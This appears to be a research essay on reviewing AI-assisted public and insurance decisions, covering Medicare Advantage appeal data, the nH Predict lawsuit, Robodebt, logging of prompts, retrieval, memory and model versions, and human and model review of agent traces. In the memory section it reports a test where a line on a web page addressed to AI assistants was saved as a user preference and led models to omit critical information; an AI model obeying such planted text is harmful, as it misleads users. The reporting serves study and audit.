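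0.18 × 0.95 = 0.171, and 0.171 + 0.82 = 0.991

So between 17% and 99% of the refusals were wrong. For all Medicare Advantage services in 2024, the range is 9% to 98%. Even these limits depend on the assumptions that appeals are always decided correctly and that a reversal always means the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

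Selection can distort the success rate in either direction. Doctors may appeal mainly the cases they expect to win, which would make refusals look worse than they are. But patients with good cases may also give up because they are too ill or, as *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests, because they cannot understand the insurer's letter. KFF found that the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and more than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year. This is weak evidence that many winnable cases go unchallenged. If the 2019 appellants had already brought most of the strong cases, the extra appeals should have lowered the success rate, though the mix of requests may also have changed.

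Success rates also depend on the insurer and on what happens after a failed appeal. In 2024, patients at Kaiser appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals, while patients at Centene won 95.5% of theirs. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers examine appeals more closely than they do in the other two markets, which have no automatic outside review.

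Reversal rates also differ by type of care. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* summarises a companion report in which insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, responded that the inspector general's reports ignore well-documented concerns about variation in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings*.

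### How far AI was involved

Neither KFF's figures nor the inspector general's summary separates refusals that AI influenced from the rest. Mello and colleagues report that 37% of large insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for prior authorisation, but they say there is little evidence on how much insurers use these tools or how well the tools work.

The closest link to AI is naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that handles requests for several insurers. It processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's review and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they processed themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* quotes a report by the news outlet STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine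 people's care needs.

The company's tool, nH Predict, is the subject of a lawsuit in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also traces the widely repeated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" to the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By the calculation above, those two numbers are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%.

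UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court has not ruled on the point. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the contractor and the tool arrived together, the increase cannot be attributed to the tool. The order also accepts evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. Yet naviHealth's refusal rates were highest for those services, at 68% and 73% respectively, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Something other than nH Predict must explain those refusals. High reversal rates are good evidence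 that the first decisions need attention, but they don't show that AI caused the errors.

### Whether the second reviewer is fresh

When the second officer opens the claim, the case software may show him the assistant's paragraph about savings. He may also press "summarise" and get the March rule again. Colorado's new law requires a reviewer who does not default to the system's output, which is harder if he has just read it.

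Human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that a health professional must already review any Medicare Advantage refusal based on medical necessity. If insurers followed that rule, a professional had already reviewed many of the refusals they later reversed on appeal. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary gives medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a professional assesses every complex request without an AI-curated summary of the file.

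Experiments on anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgement, support this concern, although the participants were not hearing appeals. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether a number has more influence when people see it before the background information or after it. The study divided the distance between a person's estimate and the suggested number by the distance between the true value and that number, so a lower score means a stronger pull. The average score was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came last, and the test statistics imply just under 290 participants. The paper reports a medium effect (*d* = 0.52), but its averages and spreads imply about 0.8, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear. The number did not come from an AI system, so the result is evidence about the order in which a reviewer reads material, not about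 AI advice.

Two other studies did involve AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. The same could happen at the council if its software lets an officer confirm a refusal with one click but requires a page of reasons to reverse it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' assessments shifted towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. Reliance rose with the confidence people felt while using the AI, so a reviewer saying he is certain is poor evidence that he reached his own view.

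AI advice also makes people less willing to leave a question open. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to commit to an answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, though it also made them more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. A benefits reviewer sometimes needs to say that the file doesn't settle the matter and write to the claimant's bank, and a fluent AI summary may discourage that.

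Hiding the AI's output also has drawbacks. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection with a sample of 4,681. The teams that decide which reports to investigate could consult an algorithm for a randomly chosen set of families, and did so in at least 73% of decisions. Access to the algorithm halved disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. However, those teams were making first decisions, whereas a reviewer hearing a complaint about an output has a particular reason not to start from it.

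A sensible order would be for the second officer to read the original documents, write down a provisional decision and only then open the summary. To check how much difference this makes, the council could hide the summary from the second officer in half its reviews, chosen at random, and compare the reversal rates.

### Houston: when the score is the evidence

The benefit claim is easy to decide again because the bank letter and the rule exist independently of the assistant. Teachers in Houston, Texas, had no equivalent. Their school district rated them partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and could end their employment over low scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept the method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check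 that their scores were correct, and it let their due process claim go to trial.

A second official looking at the same score would have been no more able to spot a mistake in it. The district also could not easily correct a single score. It had told teachers that any new analysis would have to cover the whole district, at extra cost, and might change everyone else's results. An individual review in this case required reconstructing the calculation, because its output was the fact in dispute.

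Houston still gives some support to those who favour fresh decisions. The court did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, because the district could instead stop basing decisions about teachers on a secret calculation. When the parties settled later that year, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could independently verify them. A head teacher can judge someone afresh by watching lessons and reading pupils' work. But the district would then be using a different test of good teaching, and a teacher whose score was wrong would never learn what caused the error.

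### Robodebt: when winning changes nothing for others

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It involved no machine learning. The scheme used tax records to find a person's income over a longer period, averaged it across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would truthfully have reported A$2,000 a fortnight and then zero. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

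People who appealed could get a fresh decision from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not rely on them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then the scheme had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "neither fair nor legal".

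Robodebt shows that a correct decision in one case may do little for the next person. Carney had identified the fault more than two years before the scheme ended, but the government had no obligation to act on his finding in other cases. Robodebt is therefore weaker evidence of a need for better logs. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish first-level welfare decisions with significant legal conclusions and have a way to identify systemic problems.

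### Challenging a system together

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, set out three conditions the public needs to challenge decisions about AI. People must be able to organise, power must be divided between institutions, and challengers need information from independent sources. They write about how private companies develop and use AI, but the conditions fit Robodebt well. The tribunal was separate from the department that raised the debts, but its rulings were unpublished, so they gave other recipients no information, and each person appealed alone. Change came through a test case, and a class action then brought the recipients together.

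The Minnesota lawsuit shows what evidence a collective challenge needs. UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the eight named plaintiffs. The court refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), partly because much of the evidence bears on both the individual claims and the wider group. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how the company evaluated and paid staff who made recommendations. It did not order the company to disclose the source code, data or rules behind the tool. In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for class certification, so the court had yet to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected.

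The plaintiffs' contracts said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A fresh decision that a patient was entitled to more days of care could get his money back, but it would not establish whether a doctor or a program had denied those days. To settle that, the court needs evidence of how people used the program's output, and that use can be reconstructed without the model's code.

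A fresh decision can also come too late. Patients who appealed a refusal of skilled nursing care waited around six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care before he died, and no reviewer can now examine him. A company that reconsiders a rejected job applicant may already have filled the job.

In the benefit case, the second officer can restore the claimant's entitlement from 12 May without waiting for an investigation. The council should still save the prompt and the retrieved passages before anyone cleans up the document store. It can then use them to search for other refusals since 1 April that relied on the March edition, and write to the affected people who never complained.

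## Which configuration details can change an output

The council can find its error in the prompt and the retrieved passages from 12 May if its software saved them. But the council had to choose what to log before anyone knew which items would matter. It most needed to log the material configuration items, which are those where a plausible change could alter the outcome or give somebody grounds for a challenge.

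Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often outcomes change when researchers alter one configuration detail. The most useful ones also repeat the original request unchanged, because the answer can differ even then. The difference between the two rates is the evidence of the detail's effect.

### The public-services study

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, a task that a government department might give it. Human coders had already sorted the same questions. Yorke varied the setup in ways that different organisations might reasonably choose, such as leaving out the worked examples, asking the model to reason first or telling it the historical period.

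Accuracy against the human labels varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. In one question, an MP described a women's refuge in financial crisis. Five setups labelled it law and crime and three labelled it social welfare, and either label is defensible.

Yorke also ran the default setup five times without changing it. Pairs of those runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, whereas each alternative setup disagreed with the default on between 5.0% and 11.6%. The 24.3% figure counts every question on which any of eight setups differed, so it is not comparable with the 2.78%. The closest equivalent is the 5.42% of questions that changed label at least once in the five unchanged runs.

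Yorke states most of the study's limits. It began with 17 configurations in April 2026, but the raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment storing them was deleted, and labels and scores survived for only eight. The unchanged runs date from 1 September, about five months later. They used a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, so part of the gap between 2.78% and the higher figures may come from a change in the model. The study covers only one model and one task, and it did not follow any label through to a real decision.

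*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) shows how to keep different test dates from distorting a comparison. The researchers ran the basic prompt in May and the altered prompts in August, so they reran the basic prompt in August and compared the altered prompts only with that second run. An auditor who tests a configuration should do the same, ideally by alternating changed and unchanged requests on the same day.

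### Model version

A new version of a model can score better on average and still get worse at particular cases. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked the older and newer versions of two small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. On 21% of the questions, the chance of a correct answer changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 by more than random variation across the repeats would explain. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the figure was 28%. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 percentage points, respectively, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The newer Llama got worse at physics, and the newer Qwen got worse at law.

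Cacioli also tested how well comparing one run of each Llama version detects changes. The comparison missed 42% of the questions on which the model had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. A council that ran the 12 May claim only once on the new model could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared signs that might predict which answers an update will spoil, such as the new model's low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities it gives to words. The best sign depended on the task and the update. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly answered 7,425 to a school arithmetic problem, but Qwen 3 answered 2,925. All the models in these two studies are small, so the rates may not apply to the large commercial models that a council's supplier would use.

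A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made a silent change. Sampling could also have produced this result, and two days of manual testing cannot show which was the cause.

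### Instructions

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can reverse a close decision. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models each chose the better of two answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The answer a model usually preferred changed in 5 of the 20 model-question pairs. The second prompt mostly made the choices less consistent, especially on questions that were already borderline. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) cites a radiology study in which a model gave substantially different results when researchers asked it to "determine" a liver scan's category than when they asked it to "calculate" one.

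Adding a sentence to a prompt can change a model's output. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) inserted a short cue into questions about which patient to treat first. The cue shifted the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points on average, while asking the original questions again shifted them by 1.1 points. Irrelevant sentences with similar grammar did not have the same effect, so the models were responding to the cue's content.

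A model can give consistent answers on repeated runs and still answer differently when the prompt is slightly reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick 20 genes from the same table of results under two similar wordings. Some models returned a very stable list under each wording, but the two lists had little in common. The wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so some of that difference may be a reasonable response to the instruction. Either way, a reviewer needs the exact text of the prompt, because a note saying that the assistant "was told to summarise the claim and cite the rule" could describe several prompts that lead to different summaries.

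### Retrieved passages

The order of the passages can affect an output, as can their content. *Stable-RAG* (2026) tested all 120 possible orders of the top five documents for each question and found that the model's final answer could depend on the order. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) compared changes in the labelling and order of material with exact repeats. In one comparison, the change altered 11 answers and the repeat altered four. Five of the 11 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so the accuracy score did not change.

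*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how the content of a searchable collection affects answers. Ning and Li kept the model, prompt and search method fixed and enlarged the collection of web pages that the system could search. They sent 400 questions twice with each collection. Answers from different collections disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers from the same collection, which leaves 10.25 percentage points that ordinary variation does not explain. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system answered *Devastator* both times with the small collection and *Executor* both times with the large one. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points with the larger collection.

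The same study also shows that a changed passage doesn't necessarily change the answer. On average, only about one of the eight documents retrieved for a question was the same in both collections, yet most answers kept their meaning. On a second set of 200 questions, the unexplained difference was just 2.1 points. So although the March paragraph's presence in the prompt is good reason to suspect it, the council would have to test whether it produced the error.

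### Memory

An assistant's memory can change later outputs without any visible sign. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Remembered as Brief* with 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Adding the single line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the assistant's memory made all five models more likely to omit information that could change the decision. The share of answers with such an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these answers gave no hint that anything was missing.

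If a benefits officer once asked for short summaries, the assistant might leave the line about compensation out of a summary it writes months later. Everything still in the summary would be true, so the officer would have no reason to look further.

The user may not have written every note in an assistant's memory. In another of Cahyono's tests, the assistant summarised a web page containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Two of the models always saved that line as the user's preference. One of them then left a critical item out of 93% of its later answers, and the other left one out of 84%. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line. A record of memory should therefore include where each note came from and when it was saved.

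Accurate notes can cause errors too. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) selected cases in which the stored information was correct and relevant. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without the memory to 77.3% with it. Of the answers that had been right, 19.4% became wrong, and all of those wrong answers followed the memory. The percentages are consistent with as few as 75 cases, so the rate is approximate. Even so, the result shows that confirming a stored note is true does not rule out that the note distorted the output.

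### Sampling settings

The effect of temperature varies so much between models that no general figure would be useful. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choice. A Claude 3.5 model changed its choice in most cases where the patients had different numbers of dependants.

Temperature can also change how much the order of presentation affects a model's verdicts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) splits the variation in verdicts into parts due to the prompt, the order of presentation, the combination of the two and chance differences between calls. Changing the temperature roughly tripled the part due to order for a Qwen model, from 0.055 to 0.178, but raised it only from 0.058 to 0.063 for a Gemma model.

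### Thresholds and referral to a person

Some settings determine what happens to an output without changing the output itself. UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to a human reviewer, and Yorke tested a simple version of that rule. Software flagged any output for which the model gave its leading topic code a probability below 0.99. This threshold flagged 36.0% of outputs under the default setup, and between 0.9% and 41.0% across the eight setups.

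The lowest figure came from the setup that made the model reason step by step. Nearly all its scores were close to 1, including those for labels that the human coders disagreed with. Yorke points out that when reasoning comes first, the software may have read the score before the model reached its answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Still, it shows that a policy of referring uncertain cases to an officer can send almost no cases or two in five, depending on details that a policy document would probably leave out. A person whose case narrowly missed the threshold might well want to object to that. To do so, she would need her score, how it was calculated, and the threshold.

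*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a way to notice such changes after an update. The deployer keeps a fixed set of test requests and counts how many the new version treats differently, for example by referring a request to a person where the old version answered it. The count cannot detect a change in an answer's content. If the council's assistant had summarised the claim both before and after an update but cited a different rule each time, the treatment would count as unchanged.

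### A test for a single decision

General findings can guide what to log, but a reviewer wants to know what mattered in one case. If the configuration is still available, the reviewer can measure this directly. Let *d*(*c*) be the share of runs in which the outcome differs from the original when item *c* is changed, and let *d*(0) be the share in which it differs when nothing is changed. Then

influence of *c* = *d*(*c*) − *d*(0)

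The reviewer must first decide what counts as a different outcome. Two summaries almost always differ in wording, so comparing their full text would make every item look influential. Ning and Li found that answers from the same collection disagreed 74.8% of the time when compared by exact wording. In the benefit case, the natural thing to compare is the rule that the summary cites. The original cited the March rule, so any summary that does not cite it counts as different.

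The numbers below are invented. The council runs the 12 May request 100 times unchanged, 100 times with the current rule in place of the March paragraph, and 100 times at a different temperature.

| Request | Runs that differ from the original | Influence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 5 of 100 | | |
| **Current rule supplied** | 68 of 100 | 0.63 | about 0.05 |
| **Another temperature** | 7 of 100 | 0.02 | about 0.03 |

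The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from using a limited number of runs. For the rule, it is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.05

An influence of 0.63 is more than twelve times its standard error, so the paragraph clearly mattered. The temperature's influence of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. But a range of two standard errors either side runs from about −0.05 to 0.09, so the temperature might still have changed the rule cited in as many as 9 runs out of 100. The council would need about 1,100 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error to 0.01, which would be just enough to distinguish an influence of 0.02 from zero.

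In 32 runs, the assistant still cited the March rule after the council had supplied the current one. Something else must sometimes lead it to the old rule, perhaps the standing instructions or the model's training, so the council would be unwise to rely on replacing the manual alone.

Ning and Li have published a similar calculation. It averages over many questions and subtracts the disagreement found in both states, so a change that mainly makes the system more erratic counts for less. Their method measures how much an update disturbs a whole service, whereas a reviewer settling one claim only needs to know how often that claim would have come out differently.

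The result depends heavily on which change the reviewer tries. A high enough temperature will turn any summary into nonsense, and an instruction to cite the March rule will always make the assistant cite it. The reviewer has to choose an alternative that the council might realistically have used, and should write down the reason for choosing it. Here the choice is easy because the search should have returned the current manual.

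Whether a configuration detail changes an output also depends on the case. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on eleven models to see when a user's objection makes a model change its verdict. They compared each test with an otherwise identical one without the objection. The effects were several times larger when the model had been close to the boundary between two verdicts, but questions on which the models had been certain still contributed about half of the largest total effects. A temperature setting that made no difference to one claimant could therefore matter to the next, and a council that logged full details only for borderline claims would miss many of the affected cases.

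### What the test misses

The test changes one item at a time, so it can miss items that act together. Suppose the old rule had been in both the March paragraph and the standing instructions. If the council replaced only one, the other might still lead the assistant to the old rule, and each would appear to have almost no influence. The error would go away only if the council replaced both.

The remedy is to test combinations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. Testing every combination works well for two items, but ten items form 45 pairs, which would take 4,500 runs at 100 runs per pair, and they can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways. A reviewer therefore has to choose a few combinations based on what the items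 contain. An obvious pair to try is two items that state the same old rule.

The council also cannot trace causes in the model's training. It can remove every mention of compensation from the prompt and see whether the assistant still produces the old rule. If it does, the rule probably came from training, but only the provider could investigate how it got there. Yorke's results show how comparing setups can miss a cause they all share. On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Switching setups made no difference on those questions, although the model may well have been wrong on many of them.

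Finally, an item can have no influence on the output and still give the claimant a case. For example, the software might have copied a note about her ethnic origin from an old file into the prompt. The council could run the request 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, and find that the summaries cite the same rule equally often. She could still object that the council had no right to use the information or had considered something irrelevant. She could also object to an instruction that somebody changed without authority, even if the change had no influence. This is why materiality has two halves, and measuring influence addresses only the first. A council that deleted every item with an influence near zero would destroy the evidence for such objections.

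### What published checklists ask for

Researchers who use language models also have to decide what to record, and several fields have agreed on checklists. Park and colleagues' MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, for medical studies that test a model's accuracy, has eight categories: model identification, access mode, input data, adaptation, prompt optimisation, prompt execution, the handling of randomness, and the independence of the test data. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist of 14 items that each received more than two-thirds of the votes from a panel of 80 experts.

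| | MI-CLEAR-LLM | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version and date of use** | Yes | Yes |
| **Instructions** | Full text of representative prompts, and all prompts if feasible | Exact prompts and system-wide instructions |
| **Retrieved passages** | The retrieval method and the type of input data | At most under "Customization" |
| **Memory** | Yes, when known | Yes |
| **Sampling settings** | Temperature and number of attempts | Temperature, seed and number of runs, as applicable |
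| **Thresholds and filters** | No specific item | Relevant processing of outputs, such as filtering |
| **Human involvement** | No specific item | Degree of automation and human checks on outputs |

Other lists include much the same core details. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for political scientists, calls for reporting the exact models, dates, mode of access, settings and prompts. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, include model specification, prompt design and control of randomness among six domains. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025) describes a longer list for healthcare, TRIPOD-LLM, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items.

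The lists and the experiments agree most closely on the model version and the exact instructions. Every list includes both, and changing either can alter a substantial share of individual answers while leaving the average almost unchanged. Every list also includes sampling settings, although they had no detectable influence in the worked example. Including them is still reasonable because nobody writing a list can know in advance which model will be used, and recording a temperature takes only a few characters. If a model does not let users set one, the record can include a note to that effect.

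They differ most on the retrieved passages. A medical study may use different passages for each of thousands of test questions, so its readers mostly need to know how the retrieval worked. The claimant's reviewer needs the passages themselves, because a description of the search method would have been the same in March and May and would not have shown which edition of the manual the search returned.

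GUIDE-LLM lists conversation transcripts only as an optional item, because they fell short of its panel's two-thirds threshold. This is another choice that suits research better than auditing. A scientist can usually judge a study from its prompts, code and overall results, but a reviewer of one decision has to start from the transcript, because overall results do not contain the summary that the officer read.

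People do not always follow a reporting list. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes reporting in radiology as inconsistent and highly variable, and Park and colleagues note that reviews have found such problems even in leading medical journals. Researchers want readers to trust their results, but a council or supplier that expects a complaint has less reason to be thorough. A list for decisions would therefore have to name the items that the research lists leave out: the passages retrieved for the case, the threshold that determined whether a person saw it, and what that person did.

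## When more detail stops helping the reviewer

Even if the council had saved everything, including the full prompt, each retrieved passage, the settings, the scores and every click in the officer's software, a reviewer would still have to find one superseded paragraph in it. When an AI agent has done the work, the search can be very long. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did. Those from web research tasks averaged about 287,000 tokens, roughly as much text as two novels, and the longest ran to 7.5 million.

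### The transparency paradox

Disclosing more information can leave outsiders knowing less, which Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) call the transparency paradox in *Managing Opacity*. They treat information as visible when somebody has recorded and stored it, somebody has approved its release, and outsiders can find and understand it. An organisation can record more, release more and make more of it accessible, and still make its decisions harder to follow because readers cannot pick out the item that matters.

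This can happen through carelessness, which they call inadvertent opacity, or by design, which they call strategic opacity. An organisation that has to disclose something it would rather hide can release so much other material that readers run out of time to find it. If the council answered the complaint of 9 June with a 3,000-page export from its case software, the March paragraph would be somewhere in it, but the claimant could not tell whether the official who sent it was careless or trying to hide the paragraph.

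The arrangement of records matters as well as their volume. Stohl and her co-authors recall that in the early 1970s, one of the three catalogues at the London School of Economics library listed books in the order they had arrived. Finding anything in it took a great deal of time. An ordinary log is arranged the same way, with events listed in the order they happened.

The paper proposes on theoretical grounds that transparency eventually falls as visibility rises, but it does not measure the effect or specify how much information is too much. Cobbe and colleagues cite the paradox as a reason to fit records to the likely forum. Finding the point where more detail stops helping requires experiments on readers.

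### What readers catch and miss

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some years ago that showing people a model's workings could make its large errors harder to spot. They studied simpler models than today's. In recent experiments, people check the work of language models and agents.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that works in a web browser, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants watched the agent calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and guessed it. Only three of those participants noticed, although the display listed the agent's actions.

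In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each format was used with different tasks, and the percentages are consistent with about 23 judgements per format, which would mean people caught nine wrong answers with the flowchart and fifteen with the list.

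The third study is small, but it comes closest to testing a layered record. The researchers put the list of requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each entry to the steps behind it. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old display and the new one. They caught them faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants who missed an error also felt surer of themselves with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

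Readers also notice some kinds of fault much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral situation, which in some cases had been deliberately damaged. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% flagged an error, and 66% did when it included an invented detail, but only 39% did when a necessary step was missing. Even when the reasoning was undamaged, 16% flagged an error. Confident wording made people less likely to flag errors. The participants were online workers judging moral questions, not auditors, but a summary that omits the bank letter's line about compensation has the kind of fault they caught least often.

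Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to format. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six layouts for a model's reasoning with 50 people. Participants preferred layouts that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. The preferred layouts also led to more false alarms. The examples averaged fewer than four steps, so the study is evidence about layout, not length.

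Extra material sometimes helps. In an exploratory analysis, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that when an AI's guess was wrong, people who had read AI-written arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who had read none. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested evaluative AI, a design that generally sets out evidence for and against an option instead of recommending one. People using it to report illegal content online made more accurate decisions and coped better with the AI's errors, though they did not write better reasons. Near misses reduced accuracy the most. The March rule was also a near miss, because it was a real rule on the right subject but was six weeks out of date.

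Overall, the experiments suggest that readers benefit more from something they can test, such as an assumption or a rival answer, than from a fuller account of the steps.

### Finding the decisive step in a complete trace

If people struggle with long traces, a model might search them instead. Deshpande and colleagues' TRAIL benchmark tests how well models do this. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces, split into two sets, and a model had to identify both the step where each error occurred and its type. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% across the two sets. Scores fell as traces got longer.

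In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) reran the test with a newer model and changed how it read the traces.

| How the model read the trace | Web research traces | Software repair traces |
|---|---|---|
| **All at once** (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| **All at once** (GPT-5.4, 2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| **Step by step, plus checks on the whole run** (GPT-5.4, 2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

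The newer model did no better than the old one when it read the whole trace at once, but several times better when software divided the trace for it. This is good evidence that how a reader approaches a record matters as much as the reader's ability. But the researchers work for Deepchecks, which built the method, and their score is the share of reported errors that match the experts' list, so a tool could score very well by reporting only a few obvious errors and missing all the others.

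The measure also needs a baseline. Scored only on locating errors, GPT-5.4 got 29% on web research traces when it read them whole and 82% when it read them step by step. Picking steps at random would have scored about 39%, because the experts had marked errors in about that share of the steps.

TRAIL did not give people the same test, so it has no human baseline, but it does record how long the answer key took to make. An expert took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate a trace, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours. A benefits tribunal could not spend that long on every claim.

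Longer runs are harder still. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well six leading models could find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs, compared with 63% of much shorter scientific runs. On the two longer kinds, the best models came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. Newer models may do better. Human annotators working independently reached an agreement score of 0.73 on where the first mistake was, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This means two careful people usually pick the same step, though that step may not be the right one.

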